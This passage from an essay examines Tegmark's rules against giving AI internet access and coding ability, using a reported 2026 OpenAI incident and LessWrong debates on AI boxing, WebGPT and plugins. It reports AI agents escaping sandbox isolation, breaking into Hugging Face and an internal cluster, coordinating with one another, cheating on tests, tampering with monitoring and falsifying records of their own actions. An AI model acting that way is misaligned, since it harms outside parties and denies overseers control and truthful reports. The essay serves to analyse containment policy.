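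AI was much less impressive when it had to come up with a research idea alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison was with only one technique, so the figure could be quite different for another.

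Tegmark was right that coding would let AI help build its successors. Based on this evidence, AI had probably also started to speed up that work in at least one company. But it couldn't yet do the whole job alone, and this was well short of Good's intelligence explosion.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Companies still used isolation for testing. It failed at OpenAI in July 2026, in the incident that Tegmark called a canary in the coal mine.

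OpenAI was measuring how well several models could break into software. To see what they were capable of, it left out some of the safeguards in its public products, which made isolating the models more important. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

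OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 later joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and wanted to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway, although OpenAI found some that refused.

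The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's security alerts caught the activity on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran programs on Hugging Face's servers. The company said its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on tests and tamper with the monitoring, both of which Babcock and colleagues had wanted containment to prevent. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified some of the record of their actions, though only in small trials.

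METR's investigation has limits. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report. They didn't assess the company's safeguards, so the explanation of how the isolation failed comes from OpenAI.

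The agents were never completely cut off from the internet, because OpenAI let them install software, so the incident is poor evidence about what would happen with a machine that had no connection at all. But it shows that the two rules depend on each other. The agents got onto the internet by finding flaws in software, which they could do only because they were so good with code. It is much easier to restrict the internet access of a model that can't program.

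OpenAI's models had also obtained internet access without permission during training, as early as May. The company hadn't enabled access for many of those training runs. An internal team noticed some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July didn't understand how serious it was. Nakano and colleagues had asked for more proof of safety before capable models went online in training, and by 2026 OpenAI also had to show that it could keep models offline when it hadn't enabled access.

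OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter restrictions on internet access and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning and actions. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software, so isolation wasn't the only protection that mattered. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers didn't expect better security controls alone to solve this.

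## The dispute over whether the rules existed and would have helped

The most detailed arguments about Tegmark's rules come from people who weren't responding to him. They wrote mostly on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, and some wrote in 2021 and 2022, before Tegmark made his claim. They argued about the internet rule and said very little about coding.

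### Replies to Tegmark

The newsletter post *Four Don't Dos That We Already Did With AI*, which the actor George Takei introduced, went through the TIME list and agreed that companies had done all four things. Its author's reasons were weaker than Tegmark's. The author thought a chatbot learns from each program it writes and so writes the next one faster, but writing a program for a user didn't change ChatGPT's model, which improved only when OpenAI trained a new version. Tegmark was worried about AI helping to build new versions. The author also described AI-written code as generally free of errors, although OpenAI's own researchers had warned that beginners would trust bad code from Codex. The post shows that the list persuaded people, but its author took Tegmark's word for the "conventional past wisdom" behind it.

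On LessWrong, one reader recommended the TIME essay for newcomers. The replies discussed a survey Tegmark had cited, in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Only 17% of the researchers contacted had replied, and only 149 people had answered that question. Nobody said that the four "don'ts" were famous among safety researchers or objected that Tegmark had made them up, though the discussion would have been a natural place to do either.

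The Swedish writer Mathias Sundin disagreed with Tegmark, arguing that real AI development, unlike the Omega Team's, isn't secret. This is a good answer to one danger in the story, that the owners of a powerful AI take over the world before anyone else knows it exists. When a company sells its models, outsiders can look for faults, rivals can catch up and governments can respond. Sundin's argument is weaker against the dangers behind the two rules, because a company can sell a product openly while outsiders know very little about how it trains the next one.

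### Whether developers had such a rule

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI, stated the internet rule more plainly than anyone in the boxing literature. In December 2021, he was appalled that OpenAI had given its WebGPT model access to the live web during training. He wrote that even an average person should understand that "rule number one" was not to give your AI access to the internet.

Mowshowitz's criticism is some of the best evidence for Tegmark, because he was faulting a developer for breaking what he took to be a rule, as people do when a norm exists. But he was an outside commentator, and he appealed to common sense rather than to anything OpenAI's researchers had accepted.

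One commenter agreed that putting an AGI online during training could be a fatal mistake, but replied that there had to be a line somewhere. OpenAI had explained why it thought WebGPT was on the safe side of that line, the commenter argued, so it was wrong to write as if the company weren't even pretending to take precautions. The commenter added that Mowshowitz's rule, taken literally, seemed to require anyone who started thinking about AI to unplug their computer, whatever program it was running.

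The commenter also suggested a better argument for Mowshowitz's side. If several teams judge how dangerous a project is, the team that goes ahead will often be the one that most underestimated the danger. Specialists may also consider only the harm to their own field. This is a good reason to distrust any standard that lets each company decide what is too dangerous, though it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a rule.

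In another discussion of WebGPT, somebody asked whether OpenAI had just let GPT-3 out of the box. One person answered that GPT-3 wasn't an AGI. Another concluded that the kind of organisation that would build AGI doesn't practise boxing, and that anyone who talks about boxing should admit this.

By March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, Mowshowitz was treating the matter as largely lost. He put part of *GPT-4 Right Out of the Box* (2023) under the heading "Ships That Have Sailed". A commenter on the post denied that safety advocates had ever asked for boxing. In the commenter's account, Yudkowsky warned in the early 2000s that AI would kill everyone, technology optimists suggested putting it in a box, and Yudkowsky persuaded them that the box wouldn't hold. The optimists therefore didn't bother with one in the 2020s, which astonished the safety advocates. The commenter found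 it strange to complain that something hadn't happened when nobody had said it needed to. The commenter thought a strong push for boxing might have delayed Bing's chatbot and the plugins by a year or two, though there was no way to know.

Somebody who had proposed a kind of boxing the year before replied. The proposal was to train an AI on data containing nothing about humans or computers, keep it in a sandbox, wipe its memory as often as necessary, check the art and games it made, and then sell them. The AI would have known nothing about programming, so the plan would have satisfied both of Tegmark's rules. According to the reply, worried safety people said that the plan might buy a little time but wouldn't contain an AI far above human level. When the proposer suggested using that time to study the AI and speed up alignment research, the safety people said it sounded risky. Some months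 later they decided that it was reasonable compared with what companies were doing. This is one person's recollection, but if it's accurate, some safety researchers in 2022 heard a plan much like Tegmark's list and advised against it.

Other replies also blamed the safety community. One called the neglect of boxing the community's largest failure so far, while granting that companies would probably have resisted anything that made their systems less capable. Another criticised Yudkowsky for treating every flawed security measure as worthless, when one might still slow things down or give a warning.

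The first commenter exaggerated. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy had recommended light containment in 2017 to groups that didn't yet have an AGI, and Mowshowitz had protested about WebGPT. But the commenter seems to have been right that there was no great campaign to promote this advice, which makes it less likely that it became a norm. Safety advocates may still have had a right to complain, since someone can doubt that a precaution is sufficient and still think it reckless to skip it.

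One commenter on LessWrong reacted this way to *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end*, a short post about OpenAI's announcement. The commenter had always expected boxing to fail but had assumed that developers would at least try it, and was shocked that OpenAI had let the AI out from the start. Like the critics in the tweet that Tegmark retold, the commenter had wrongly predicted what developers would do.

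Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, unintentionally provided some of the strongest evidence that no such norm existed. In August 2022 he wrote that he might change his mind about the value of keeping AI off the internet, and that he didn't know whether anyone had a link to somebody making the case for it. He is unlikely to have needed a link if keeping AI offline had been conventional wisdom among safety researchers. In the same discussion, another participant couldn't name anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic who seemed interested in extensive boxing, and knew of only a small minority at DeepMind who thought about it.

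### The argument over WebGPT

Christiano was answering Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. They disagreed about whether OpenAI should have built WebGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Nakano and colleagues trained to answer questions using a text-only browser. Habryka was partly responding to one of its lead researchers, Jacob Hilton, who had defended the project in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). (LMs are language models.)

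Hilton reasoned that a more capable AI needs less access to the outside world to do harm. He therefore thought that mild restrictions wouldn't provide much safety, and that heavy ones would be hard to justify because they make research so expensive. He preferred to assess the risks carefully beforehand and monitor the models. If researchers did this, he thought giving weak models web access early would help, because people would discover the problems and learn to handle them while the stakes were still low.

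Habryka said he didn't understand the argument, because if capable models can do great harm with very little access, that seems like a reason to restrict their access a great deal. He accepted that boxing is burdensome, but he thought OpenAI's main job was to set an example by taking obvious precautions, and that skipping them for that reason was the kind of attitude that could lead to human extinction. He also thought milder restrictions would do some good by making it harder for an AI to learn how the world works and how to manipulate people.

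His main objection was to training a model on the open web. He didn't think GPT-3 was dangerous with a browser, but he expected reinforcement learning on the web to reward models for acting on the world, where they can cause permanent effects that are hard to supervise. He feared that WebGPT would encourage others to train models this way. He favoured looking for dangerous behaviour early, but only with strong safeguards and a clear message that this kind of research should soon stop, and he thought OpenAI hadn't made that clear.

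Another participant pointed out that Facebook had done something similar first, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI for the precedent. Somebody replied that Facebook's system only received documents from a search engine, while WebGPT could start new searches and click on links. Habryka was worried about the precedent of giving a model the second kind of access.

Christiano thought the danger came mostly from making models smarter. A company that wants an assistant to answer questions accurately can let a weaker model look things up, or keep a model offline and make it smart enough to manage without the web. Christiano preferred weaker models with more access, because he thought an AI smart enough to cause serious trouble online could very likely cause it offline too. It would have access to the company's internal systems and would be helping to improve the company's AI, and he thought these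 gave it much better opportunities to cause trouble than a browser did.

Christiano and Habryka weren't arguing about coding, but if an untrustworthy AI gains more power from helping to improve AI than from browsing the web, Tegmark's coding rule addresses a bigger danger than his internet rule. However, Christiano didn't propose a coding ban, and his preference for weaker models that can do more useful things counts against one.

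He thought that a norm against web access would probably do more harm than good. It would mainly raise the level of ability at which people started to consider an AI dangerous. Laboratories might then build very capable models, feel safe because the models were offline, and face a catastrophe if one got out. He compared web access to a knife, and argued that developers should build only AIs that wouldn't stab them when their backs were turned. Making all the knives plastic was, in his view, a poor substitute. He favoured several layers of protection, but thought that changes to the details of training would help more than a ban on browsing.

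Christiano had a stake in the dispute, because he had helped suggest WebGPT and had told its researchers early on that he thought the case for risk was very weak. He believed OpenAI probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the case had been strong. But he also said he was afraid OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases where there were quite good arguments against them. So although he rejected the internet rule, he shared some of Tegmark's doubt that companies would restrain themselves.

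Habryka admired Christiano's research but thought other people's plans depended on boxing. Those people intended to get useful work out of AI systems they didn't fully trust, partly by resetting the systems regularly and giving them no long-term memory. An AI with direct internet access could store information elsewhere and retrieve it after a reset. Christiano answered that even under those plans, the AI would have better ways to cause trouble than the internet.

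### From reading to acting

The 2023 plugins increased the potential for harm because they let ChatGPT act on websites as well as read them. Hilton had called training models on tasks that require real-world side effects a "bright line" that people should consider carefully before crossing. WebGPT was meant to avoid such side effects by only following links, which sends a type of request that isn't supposed to change anything. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that many websites break this convention, so following a link can delete a file or ban a user.

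OpenAI's limits on the plugins were also uneven. The safety researcher davidad (2023) noted that the company kept ChatGPT's code interpreter offline for safety, yet its partnership with Zapier let the same model carry out more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. Somebody replied that the model had no goals, so it might be dangerous in the way a self-driving car is but would never take over the world. The answer was that a model without goals can still simulate a character that has them.

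Mowshowitz conceded that plugins changed less than they seemed to, since anyone with access to the API could already write a program that connected GPT-4 to the web. The internet rule therefore depends on the third item on Tegmark's list, about public APIs, because a company can't keep a model offline if its customers can connect it themselves.

He still thought plugins could add to the risk, because they made it easier for ordinary users to connect the model and for developers to build new tools, and because they encouraged bad habits. OpenAI could also train the model to use them well, which its customers couldn't easily do. He cited the software company Wolfram, which had made a mathematics plugin and wrote that ChatGPT had learned in training when to use it. A calculation has no side effects, so this didn't cross Hilton's line, but training a model to order groceries would.

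OpenAI defended the plugins with an argument much like Hilton's, saying that a gradual release would let it study their real-world use and safety. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post also thought it better for badly flawed models to fail publicly while the stakes were low. Another replied that people who saw only more privacy breaches, scams and ransomware might get used to them and underestimate what a much more capable AI could do. *ChatGPT plugins the beginning of the end* doubted that people could act on what they learned from such failures, because businesses would soon rely on connected models so heavily that switching them off would be economically unacceptable.

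### The arguments after July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Hilton's premise, because OpenAI's agents used their permission to install software to get onto the internet. His hope that people would learn from early problems looks less well founded. By then, companies had five years of experience with models that used the internet, yet OpenAI's leaders misjudged the warning from its training runs only weeks before they learned of the attack. But the damage was limited and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards, so this may still count as learning while the stakes were fairly low.

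Hilton had also considered, but didn't find persuasive, the argument that there might be a period when AI could do serious damage but couldn't yet escape from a sandbox, and that bad habits formed earlier would be especially harmful then because isolation would still work if people used it. By July 2026, OpenAI's models could both do damage and get past at least one company's isolation, so any such period had ended for sandboxes of that quality.

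Habryka's worry about AI systems that persist and coordinate looks justified. OpenAI's agents got past the barriers between them, and many were inclined to cheat on the test. He might have expected this behaviour from models whose training rewards whatever works. But training on programming problems with automatic tests can also reward cheating, so the incident doesn't show that training on the web caused it.

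Christiano's view that an AI dangerous online is probably dangerous offline holds up best. The agents took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, the kind of internal target he thought mattered more than the web. He judged less well how much isolation could protect outsiders. If OpenAI had kept the agents completely offline, they might still have attacked its own systems, but they couldn't have reached Hugging Face. Companies also didn't make the trade he recommended, since they both gave their models more access and made them much smarter.

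His warning about false confidence applies to the test, because OpenAI relied on isolation to make up for the safeguards it had left out. Keeping a model offline is a useful precaution, but it becomes dangerous when a company treats it as a reason to remove other safeguards.
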